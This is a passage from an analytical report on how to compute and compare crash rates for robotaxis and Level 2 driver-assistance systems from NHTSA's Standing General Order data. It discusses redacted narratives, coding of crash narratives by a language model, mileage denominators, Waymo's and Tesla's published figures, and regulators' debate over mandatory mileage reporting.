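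Limiting the count to crashes that meet a five-day criterion only partly corrects for the June 2025 break, because tow-aways qualify. If fleets had their vehicles towed more often out of caution, the count of serious crashes would rise even if crashes were no more severe. Ignoring tows of the automated vehicle when deciding which crashes qualify avoids this problem but leaves far fewer crashes to analyze.

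### Redacted and incomplete narratives

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three public fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds the text until its chief counsel decides on the request. For nearly a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every narrative, and it then released all 17, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Readers could identify the crashes that happened under remote control only from the released text.

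Redacted narratives are a much larger problem for Level 2 systems. Electrek found that Tesla redacts the narrative in virtually all of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. Without the narratives, an analyst can't tell which of Tesla's reports describe non-crashes or cases where the driver had already taken over. Keeping all of Tesla's reports makes its count too high relative to other manufacturers' counts after such cases are removed from theirs, and dropping them all removes one of the largest fleets from the comparison.

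Even a complete narrative can leave out facts that the company entered elsewhere on the form. Jang had a language model judge from the narratives whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police, and compared the answers with the form. The model wrongly answered "no" for some crashes because the narrative never mentioned the decisive fact. This happened in 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury and 17.9% of those with an airbag deployment. In 46.3% of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the model answered "no" and the narrative did not mention the police. Analysts can address this by taking facts from the form when they are recorded there, as Teoh and colleagues did with airbags, and using the narrative only for the rest.

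### Coding by people and by language models

Teoh and colleagues accepted a classification if at least two of the three authors agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They call this method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with fixed instructions and a fixed list of permitted answers. Jang measured the model's accuracy by comparing its answers with facts on the form that it had not seen.

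| Fact | Share of crashes checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On a public road | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Injury severity | 23.5% | 97.9% |
| Tow because of damage | 24.8% | 95.6% |
| Airbag deployment | 39.6% | 95.3% |
| Automation engaged at impact | 98.2% | 93.3% |
| Automated vehicle hit the other or got hit | 60.5% | 86.7% |
| Lighting | 39.6% | 85.6% |
| Automated vehicle's movement before the crash | 97.4% | 83.0% |
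| Type of crash | 63.5% | 74.4% |

The high scores for injuries, tows and airbags apply to a minority of crashes. The 93.3% score for engagement is hard to interpret. Jang had already removed the filings that did not confirm engagement, so every "no" from the model counted as an error. The model marked the system as not engaged in 174 crashes, or 6.7% of those checked, which is the whole shortfall. But the form covers the 30 seconds before the crash, while the model's answer covers the moment of impact, so both can be right. The score is therefore of little use for judging whether those 174 crashes were correctly excluded.

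An average can also hide a bias. In 26 crashes, the damaged areas recorded on the form indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model reached the same conclusion in only seven, although it was instructed to consider only the geometry of the contact. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the framing of the narratives, which the operators write, and so uses the form for this question. In a separate test, changing only the operator's name altered the model's judgement of whether a crash was police-reportable in 14% of cases. Human coders read the same company-written texts, and neither study measured whether they also adopt the companies' framing.

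A better model can't recover a fact that the text omits. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six leading models police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas, averaging 35 words. The models could answer "unknown", and did so for more than half of the values. Their other answers matched the official record 88% to 95% of the time. Agreement depended more on the question than on the model. The best model matched the record on whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved in 97.5% of crashes, but no model matched it on lighting in even 1%, because the models nearly always answered "unknown". After correction for chance agreement, simple keyword rules did about as well as the best model. Robotaxi narratives come from companies and mostly describe minor crashes, so these percentages don't apply to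 them, but there is still reason to test each field separately.

### The fixes IIHS asked for

Much of this work is necessary only because of how NHTSA collects and publishes the data. In a letter to the agency on 28 April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked for mileage reporting and several changes to the crash data.

| Problem | Requested change |
|---|---|
| Several records per crash | One up-to-date record per crash, or at least a mark on the main one |
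| Unreliable identifiers | Identifiers that are never missing and stay the same between releases |
| Redaction | No redaction of whole narratives, and clear guidance on the rest, such as road names |
| Unclear reporting basis | A field showing whether the crash met the criteria for serious or for minor crashes |
| Vague damage descriptions | Codes for types of damage, such as a scratched bumper or a damaged sensor, and narratives more specific than "minor damage" |
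| Crash type only in the narrative | The crash-type codes that NHTSA's other databases use |
| Unclear who was driving | The exact SAE level in use immediately before impact |
| Ambiguous "Remote" entry | Separate, defined entries for remote driving and remote assistance |
| Injury scale unlike that of police data | KABCO, the police scale from K (killed) to O (no apparent injury) |

IIHS also wants NHTSA to keep the narratives, which remain useful for investigating defects and for smaller studies.

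In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA left the order unchanged but said it would consider better ways to publish the data. It could therefore still make changes that require nothing new from companies, such as marking the main record and stabilising the identifiers. Damage codes and the level of automation at impact would require a new form, so NHTSA probably can't add them until the permanent regulation.

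## What should the count be divided by?

Once the crashes in a count are comparable, an analyst divides the count by a measure of exposure. Ideally, this measure reflects how many opportunities the vehicles had for that kind of crash. It should also cover the same vehicles, places, period and mode of operation as the crashes. Exposure figures rarely meet these conditions exactly, and a poor match can distort a rate by more than the real difference in safety between two fleets.

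### Choosing the unit

Miles are the usual unit for road crashes, but hours, trips, vehicles and passenger-miles are also possible, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, a robotaxi fleet that averages 30 miles per hour in suburbs could have fewer crashes per mile than one that averages 12 in a city centre, but more crashes per hour.

| | Suburban fleet | City-centre fleet |
|---|---|---|
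| Miles | 6 million | 6 million |
| Hours | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Trips | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| Crashes | 24 | 30 |
| Crashes per million miles | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes per 100,000 hours | 12 | 6 |
| Crashes per 100,000 trips | 4 | 2 |

The city-centre fleet crashes 25% more often per mile but half as often per hour, because its cars take much longer to cover each mile. Miles are the better unit for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes when they replace human drivers, since a journey across town is about the same length whoever drives. Hours suit events that can happen to a stationary car, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Trips suit events tied to picking people up and dropping them off, such as a passenger opening a door into a cyclist's path.

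Vehicles are easy to count but make a poor denominator when some cars barely use the system. Tesla reported 6.4 billion miles for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineering professor Koopman (2025) divided those miles by the roughly 2.9 million US cars equipped with FSD and got only about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the feature's whole life.

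A passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile, so passenger-miles measure how much transport a fleet provides. If a robotaxi carries one passenger for half of its miles and nobody for the rest, its crash rate per passenger-mile is twice its rate per vehicle mile. Vehicle miles are the practical choice for comparisons with human drivers, because the Federal Highway Administration publishes human drivers' mileage by urban area and type of road.

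### Matching the miles to the crashes

Teoh and colleagues judged 89 of Waymo's crashes between 2021 and 2024 possibly police-reportable, but only 64 of them happened in driverless operation. Dividing all 89 by Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles for the period would give 1.78 crashes per million miles, 39% above the correct figure of 1.28.

A mismatch in geography has the same effect. If a company has 30 crashes nationwide, 12 of them in California, and publishes mileage only for California, where it drove 6 million miles, the correct California rate is 2 crashes per million miles, but dividing the national count by the California mileage gives 5. Matching the time period matters most when a fleet is growing fast. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024, so dividing the 2024 crashes by the 2023 miles would overstate the rate more than fourfold.

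Comparing a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles can be just as misleading. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, as Waymo explains on its safety page, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet's rate normally counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers do would appear to crash about 1.7 times as often if its rate were compared with 1.9.

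### Adjusting the human rate for road, place and time

Highways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard prepared for European regulators, gives rates for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, in North America from January to October 2025. Crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint occurred 0.21 times per million miles on highways and 1.00 times on local access roads. The rate was 0.51 for all roads together and 0.75 without highways. A robotaxi fleet that stayed off highways and matched these drivers' rate of 0.75 would therefore look almost 50% worse than them if the benchmark were the all-roads rate of 0.51.

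Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time, from the human crash and mileage counts. These roads accounted for 22% of the human crashes. Even without them, the human rate varied from 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in the Phoenix area to 2.40 in the San Francisco area. Reporting rules may explain part of that difference, since Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was $300 and California's was $1,000.

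Crash rates also vary within a city, and robotaxis don't spread their driving in the same way as private cars. Waymo therefore reweights the human benchmark. The method divides a city into small areas, calculates the human crash rate in each, and averages these rates according to where the fleet drives:

reweighted benchmark = sum over all areas of (area's share of the fleet's miles × human crash rate in the area)

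Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If they did 70% of their driving in the centre, as a particular automated fleet does, their rate would be 4.8. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% higher than people's overall rate but almost 40% lower than the rate adjusted for where the fleet drives.

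The choice of area can make a large difference to the human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is adjusted upward for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, its human rate for Phoenix is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, the same as in Teoh and colleagues' data, and the two sources are also close for Los Angeles. For San Francisco, however, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6 and theirs is 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the counties where it operates and gives the most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach compares its cars with people driving in more similar places, but it needs accurate human mileage for small areas, which is harder to obtain than a regional total.

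Neither source adjusts for time of day. Waymo notes that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage it uses is an annual average. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo's cars may do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, or they may have less of an advantage in the dark. Mileage by hour for both groups would help separate these explanations. If the cars drive a larger share of their miles at night, the all-day benchmark is too low and makes them look worse relative to people than they are.

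### Empty cars

For injuries, exposure depends on how many people are at risk as well as how far the vehicles drive. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside, but 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers in the Waymo.

Jang estimated how much this affects comparisons of severity, using 167 driverless crashes from several companies and a national sample of human crashes.

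| Group | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| All ADS | 0.28 |
| Empty ADS | 0.14 |
| Occupied ADS | 0.44 |
| Human-driven | 0.66 |

The gap between human-driven vehicles and all ADS vehicles is 0.375. Counting only occupied ADS vehicles reduces it to 0.218, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. This estimate is rough, because only 80 of the crashes involved an occupied ADS vehicle, and paid trips may also differ from empty repositioning trips in route, time and speed. The shares describe what happens once a crash has occurred. A crash rate for occupied cars would require the miles driven with passengers, which Waymo does not publish. Dividing the 33 crashes of occupied Waymos by all 50 million driverless miles would make the rate too low.

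Whether to correct for occupancy depends on the purpose of the comparison. An outcome that doesn't depend on who is in the car is a better measure of how well the system drives. Waymo notes that the airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Through June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle than the human benchmark, and also 82% fewer injury crashes. The injury reduction would be about 74% without the correction for unreported crashes, which applies only to the injury benchmark. Occupancy is unlikely to account for most of Waymo's advantage, because the airbag reduction should then be much smaller than the injury reduction.

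An estimate of how many people get hurt needs no correction for empty cars. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but add that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. For example, people might drive 10 million miles with 4 injury crashes per million, or 40 in total. If robotaxis with an 80% lower rate took over these journeys but drove another 10 million miles empty, they would have 16 injury crashes, a fall of 60% rather than 80%. The benefit would disappear if the robotaxis drove five miles for every human mile they replaced. However, robotaxi trips that people would otherwise have made on foot or by train replace no human driving, so any crashes on them are additional.

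### Level 2: miles that the driver chooses

Level 2 crash counts should be divided by the miles driven with the system on, but the driver decides when to use it. Reuters (2026) cites research showing that motorists often avoid using driver assistance in complicated traffic. Miles driven with the system on therefore tend to be easier than miles driven manually.

From 2018 to 2023, Tesla published quarterly crash rates with and without Autopilot, its older Level 2 system. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024; preprint 2023) describes these as the only national source of Level 2 crash rates. Until November 2022, drivers used Level 2 systems almost exclusively on freeways, so Tesla was comparing freeway driving with driving on all kinds of roads.

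In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures, citing errors that included double-counted crashes and invalid or duplicated mileage records. It also merged two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. The merged rate should have fallen between the two original ones, but it was higher than both in 8 of 11 quarters. In the first quarter of 2020 it did fall between them, but it implied that Teslas had driven about six times as far without active safety features as with them, which is implausible because automatic emergency braking is on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall could not determine the cause. For early 2021, Tesla's revised rates were 22 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 102 without it. The earlier report had given 49 for manual driving with active safety features, so the revision made Autopilot's advantage look much larger.

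Tesla now reports on FSD. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the figures from the October 2026 update, which covers twelve months in North America. A collision counts as major if an airbag or similar restraint deploys.

| Driving | Million miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| FSD | 6.01 | 0.17 |
| Manual Tesla with active safety features | 2.03 | 0.49 |
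| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 0.66 | 1.51 |

Tesla presents this as nine times fewer major collisions than the US average, but by Tesla's own account, that average counts crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many of these crashes involve no airbag deployment. For Reuters, a former NHTSA statistician recalculated an earlier Tesla claim of a tenfold advantage using airbag crashes on both sides, and it shrank to about threefold. Teslas are also newer, averaging 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have more safety features. In the October figures, even manually driven Teslas do three times better than the US average Tesla uses, which is about the gap that comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes would produce by itself.

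Comparing FSD with manual driving in other Teslas avoids that mismatch because the cars record both kinds of crash the same way. Tesla's dashboard for European regulators breaks these figures down by road type, using North American data from January to October 2025.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Difference |
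|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

The overall difference of 61% is partly due to FSD's larger share of highway miles. Waymo's reweighting method also works here, with road types in place of areas. Weighting the manual rates by FSD's mix of roads lowers the manual benchmark from 0.51 to 0.39 and FSD's advantage to 49%.

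The mix of roads also affects trends. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if the rate on each type of road stayed the same. Comparing rates separately for each road type avoids this problem.

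Tesla acknowledges that its figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and leaves a person to drive when it is hard to see. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety, and that difficult conditions are five times as dangerous as easy ones and make up 30% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles. FSD's crash rate would still be 45% lower. This example assumes a large difference in driving conditions, and Tesla has not published the data needed to tell how large the actual difference is.

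The cars and drivers may also differ. The FSD figures in the dashboard include only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group also includes older cars. Koopman adds that owners who pay for FSD may be safer drivers or live in areas with better roads.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, whereas the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash to escape a situation that FSD created, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. A longer window would add some of these crashes to FSD's total, along with others that the driver caused. But the five-second rule is unlikely to explain the whole difference between FSD's crash rate and the manual rate. Manual driving over the same number of miles on the same mix of roads would have produced about 750 major collisions, and Tesla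 counted 382 for FSD. For the rule to explain that gap, it would have to exclude almost as many FSD crashes as it includes.

Tesla also claims, based on 100 million kilometres, that crashes in the European Union are 4.1 times less likely with FSD than with manual driving (ecomento, *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa*, 2026). At FSD's North American rate, that distance would produce only about 12 major collisions, too few for a reliable breakdown by road type.

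Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026, asking it to require companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Total mileage would allow only crude comparisons, such as the 61% figure for FSD. A breakdown by road type would allow the adjustment that reduces that figure to 49%, and mileage by weather, traffic and time of day would help show how much of the remaining 49% comes from easier driving.

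## What can be done when the exposure figures are not published?

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. To calculate a rate, an analyst therefore needs mileage that a company publishes voluntarily or reports to a state. If neither is available, the analyst has to estimate the mileage or use a method that does not need it. People have tried both for robotaxis, and some of the resulting figures are wrong by a factor of two or more.

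### Who publishes mileage

Waymo publishes the most data. Its safety page lists 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, divided among five areas that range from Phoenix (92.1 million) to Atlanta (8.6 million). Anyone can download the miles for each location and the identifiers of the federal crash reports behind the company's rates, and use them to check those rates against NHTSA's file (Waymo, 2025).

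Tesla began publishing robotaxi mileage by city in October 2026. Tesla's cars drove 3.1 million miles without a safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October, about two thirds of them in Austin, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains that the total leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver. Jang notes that only a few operators publish a usable denominator.

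In California, robotaxi companies report their mileage to the Public Utilities Commission. *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* used these filings to analyse more than 86 million miles driven between August 2023 and December 2025. Waymo does not publish the crash rate of its occupied cars, but the 54% share can be used to estimate it. If the same share applied to Waymo's 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, passengers were on board for about 27 million of them. Occupied Waymos had 33 police-reportable crashes in those years, which would be about 1.2 per million miles, close to the 1.28 for all driverless Waymos. This would mean that empty and occupied cars crash about equally often per mile, although the 54% comes from one state and partly from a later period.

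### The dispute over mandatory mileage

In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on renewing the order's paperwork approval. IIHS asked the agency to require standardised monthly mileage by location for whole fleets. NHTSA refused in May because the order is an early-warning tool. Its reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), notes that the agency has the power to ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

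With that power, NHTSA can get a denominator for a company it already suspects. The power is less useful for deciding which company to investigate first, because a rate would help with that decision too. Researchers outside the agency benefit only if NHTSA publishes the figures.

Three other organisations that commented did not ask for mileage. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's trade association, came closest when it complained that the crash data have limited use because nobody has normalised them by vehicles or miles. It then proposed collecting less data, with no Level 2 reports, no ADS reports for damage under $1,000, and a window of 5 seconds before the crash instead of 30, as in a United Nations regulation it cites. None of these changes would supply the missing exposure figures. The association said it could support a national data repository if states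 were barred from imposing their own reporting rules, but it did not say whether the repository should contain mileage.

Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing non-profit, supported the renewal and focused on the numerator. It objected to redacted narratives and to the rule that manufacturers must report only crashes they have notice of. It cited Ford, which had telematics to monitor its BlueCruise driver assistance but had not designed them to transmit crash data. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to be required to find such crashes if they are technically able to monitor their cars.

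AAMVA, the state motor vehicle administrators' association, also supported renewal. Its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) objected to the higher reporting threshold for minor ADS crashes, because patterns among minor failures can reveal a defect before a serious crash does. This is reasonable, but a rise in minor crashes on wet roads, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how much more the fleet drove in the rain. AAMVA also asked for a field showing whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and NHTSA answered that the form already has one.

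### How much work would mileage reports be?

NHTSA objects that reporting mileage would add to companies' work, and its own figures can be used to estimate how much. It estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at 2 hours per report and about $126 per hour. If each of the 67 ADS companies filed a monthly mileage report, the 804 additional reports a year would take 1,608 hours and cost the industry about $200,000. Those hours equal 8% of the current total and 13% of the 12,111 hours that NHTSA says it has saved since the previous approval.

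The estimate leaves out the work of setting up the reports, and 2 hours per report may be too little for a fleet that operates in many cities. But even a full working day per report would add only about a third to the present burden. Robotaxi operators already have the figures. Waymo publishes them, Tesla's web page has a live counter, and companies that carry passengers in California compile them for the state.

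IIHS argued that the total reporting burden could fall if NHTSA brought its criteria closer to those for police reports. In the IIHS study, 78% of the crashes left after data cleaning did not meet the police-report criteria. NHTSA expects 2,615 monthly reports on less serious ADS crashes each year, and dropping just under a third of them would free enough time for the mileage reports. AAMVA would presumably oppose this change, since it wants more minor crashes reported.

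The objection is stronger for Level 2 cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that NHTSA underestimates the work because manufacturers must check every crash they hear of, including those that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year under a separate rule. If checking each one against the order took half an hour, the total would be about 9,000 hours, more than the 8,084 hours NHTSA estimates for all Level 2 reporting. That work is for screening crashes, though, and is little guide to the work of reporting mileage. A harder problem is that a manufacturer needs telemetry to know how far its customers drove with the system on, and some cars may not send that information.

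NHTSA could therefore require ADS companies to report their mileage with only a modest burden, and treat Level 2 systems separately. It also refused to require mileage because the order serves to find defects, but that reflects a choice about the programme's purpose.

### Estimating mileage from milestones

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) needed crash rates for four cities to show how an insurer might price robotaxi cover in a new one. The numerator was 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. For the denominator, Jang took two totals that Waymo had announced, 170.7 million miles through December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, and interpolated to the start and end of the period. This gave about 116 million miles and a rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles. Jang then divided the miles among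 the cities in proportion to the miles Waymo had driven in each through December 2025.

To allow for error, the paper uses mileages from 100 to 130 million and gives a range of 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles. With 648 crashes, the correct range is 5.0 to 6.5. The published range fits a count of about 627, so it may come from an earlier version of the data.

Jang's mileage estimate is also too low. EVMagz lists Waymo's miles by city through June 2025, and Waymo's own page gives later totals. By these figures, the fleet drove 119.3 million miles in the four cities from July 2025 to March 2026, already more than Jang's estimate for a longer period. Adding a third of the next quarter's miles to represent April brings the total to about 135 million, without counting any of June 2025.

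| City | Crashes | Million miles, Jang | Crashes per million miles, Jang | Million miles, from city totals | Crashes per million miles, from city totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 42.3 | 6.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 38.0 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 40.5 | 4.6 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 5.2 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.6 | 135.1 | 4.8 |

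The overall rate is about 16% too high, but Austin's is almost double what it should be. Waymo had driven in Phoenix for years and had only recently expanded in Austin, so a city's share of all past miles doesn't reliably indicate its share of recent ones. In Jang's figures, Austin has the highest crash rate of the four cities, 3.5 times that of Phoenix. With the city totals, San Francisco has the highest, at 1.7 times that of Phoenix. These errors matter because the paper's pricing model learns from the differences between cities.

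Another, smaller mismatch raises every rate in the table somewhat. Jang kept all Waymo crashes in which the automation was verifiably engaged, including any with a safety driver, but the miles are all driverless.

Interpolation works best between two published totals for the same city, because the analyst then knows how far the fleet drove between those dates and has to estimate only how the miles were spread over that period.

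### The Tesla robotaxi rate

Before October 2026, anyone who wanted a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis had to work out the mileage from company statements. Three successive estimates look very consistent.

| Crashes | Miles | Source of the mileage | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | Tesla's statement on an earnings call | 62,500 |
| 9 | 500,000 | A chart in Tesla's earnings report for late 2025 | 55,000 |
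| 14 | 800,000 | Extrapolation from about 700,000 miles through November 2025 | 57,000 |

The first two estimates come from Electrek, which read the second mileage off the chart. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, credits Electrek with the third as well, and Fortune (2026) describes the extrapolation. The estimates are consistent partly by accident, because the second and third rows use different mileage totals for the same date, November 2025. With 700,000 miles instead of 500,000, the rate for the nine crashes would have been one per 78,000 miles.

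Both Fortune articles also describe the later mileage as "paid miles". If Tesla counted only miles with a paying passenger, and its cars drove about the same share of their miles without one as Waymo's do in California, the fleet had covered nearly 1.5 million miles by mid-January. The crash rate would then be one per 106,000 miles, about half the published rate.

Comparing the robotaxis with human drivers is a bigger problem. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares Tesla's one crash per 57,000 miles with one per 500,000 miles for human drivers, which gives the robotaxis a crash rate nearly nine times as high. But the human figure covers only crashes reported to the police, while Tesla must report much more minor ones. The human figure also covers all roads, including freeways, and counts a collision between two cars once rather than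 once for each car. The table shows how the result changes when these mismatches are reduced.

| Comparison | Tesla, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 crashes against police-reported crashes nationwide | 17.5 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Human rate per crashed vehicle, without freeways, from the IIHS study | 17.5 | 4.06 | 4.3 |
| Also keeping only 22% of Tesla's crashes as police-reportable | 3.9 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

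IIHS found the 22% share among other companies' crashes up to 2024. Tesla's share is probably higher, since its service started after NHTSA had dropped some of the most minor crashes from the reporting rules. The last row also amounts to only about three crashes, too few to rank Tesla against human drivers. Still, the mismatched definitions could account for most or all of the ninefold gap.

EVXL's other comparison uses Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for ordinary Tesla drivers. On that basis, the robotaxis crash four times as often. This comparison is fairer because both rates include minor collisions, although Tesla's definition of a minor collision may not match NHTSA's. Electrek estimates that human drivers crash once every 200,000 miles, allowing for unreported crashes, which gives a similar ratio of 3.5.

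The safety monitors bias the comparison in Tesla's favour. The service started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. The 14 crashes are therefore those that the system and the monitor together failed to prevent. Electrek points out that nobody outside Tesla knows how many other crashes the monitors prevented, so the rate for the system alone could be much higher.

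Electrek's comparison with Waymo has the opposite mismatch. Electrek divided 125 million driverless miles by all 1,267 Waymo crashes in the federal file, including those during supervised driving, and got one crash per 98,600 miles. This overstates Waymo's driverless crash rate.

Tesla has since started to drive without monitors. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reports that the company's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" in July 2026. The Standing General Order has no category of notable incidents, so nobody can compare this count with another company's.

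The October safety report is more useful. It reports zero injuries caused by a robotaxi, zero airbag deployments and zero pedestrians or cyclists struck in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions and 4.1 airbag collisions over that distance. To its credit, Tesla counts crashes that happened while a remote operator was assisting or driving. However, its injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla mentions one that it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and somebody went to hospital. Human benchmarks normally include such crashes, so unless Tesla also removed them from its 9.1, the fair comparison is at least 1 against 9.1.

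By the autumn, the federal file contained 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Dividing the 43 reports by the 3.1 million miles gives a misleading rate of about 14 per million, because the two figures cover different driving. The reports go back to 2025 and include crashes with a monitor on board, some as recent as August 2026, while the miles start in January 2026 and exclude monitored driving. Motorhead concluded in November that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were rising faster than their miles. Any such trend depends on how the monitored miles are counted, because Tesla has been replacing monitored driving with unmonitored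 driving.

Calculating a usable rate would require counting the crashes without a monitor since 22 January by severity. The published mileage now makes that calculation possible for the six cities it covers.

### Comparing the mix of crashes

An analyst can also leave mileage out altogether and ask what kinds of crashes a fleet has. If 5% of a fleet's crashes involve only one vehicle, compared with 20% of human drivers' crashes, the share ratio is 0.25. Both shares are crashes divided by crashes, so the miles cancel. The share ratio has a simple relation to the rate ratios that mileage would have supplied:

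share ratio = rate ratio for one type of crash ÷ rate ratio for all crashes

A share ratio of 0.25 means that the fleet's advantage in single-vehicle crashes is four times its overall advantage, or that its disadvantage is a quarter of its overall disadvantage. The shares alone are not enough to determine which applies. Drug-safety analysts make similar comparisons of report shares when they do not know how many people take a drug.

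Waymo's figures through June 2026 include mileage, so we can calculate both shares and rates and see how they differ. The human numbers in the table are the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human | Waymo | Rate ratio | Share, human | Share, Waymo | Share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 0.04 | 39% | 8% | 0.21 |
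| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.03 | 7% | 1% | 0.16 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 0.52 | 17% | 48% | 2.9 |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Per mile, Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers do. These crashes still make up nearly three times as large a share of Waymo's injury crashes as of human drivers', because Waymo's rates for other types are even further below the human rates. Someone who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that Waymo's cars are especially prone to front-to-rear crashes.

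Jang's crash-mix study covers every ADS operator in the federal file. After the cleaning described earlier, it proceeds as follows:

1. Keep driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the last year with national data on human crashes.
2. Keep only crashes serious enough to resemble police-reported ones, under five alternative definitions.
3. Sort them by type, using a language model to read the narratives.
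4. Calculate each type's share and divide it by the share in NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, restricted to similar driving.
5. Repeat the calculation with the human crashes reweighted to match the automated cars' surroundings, such as intersections, lighting and speed limits.
6. Accept a difference only if it appears in every version.

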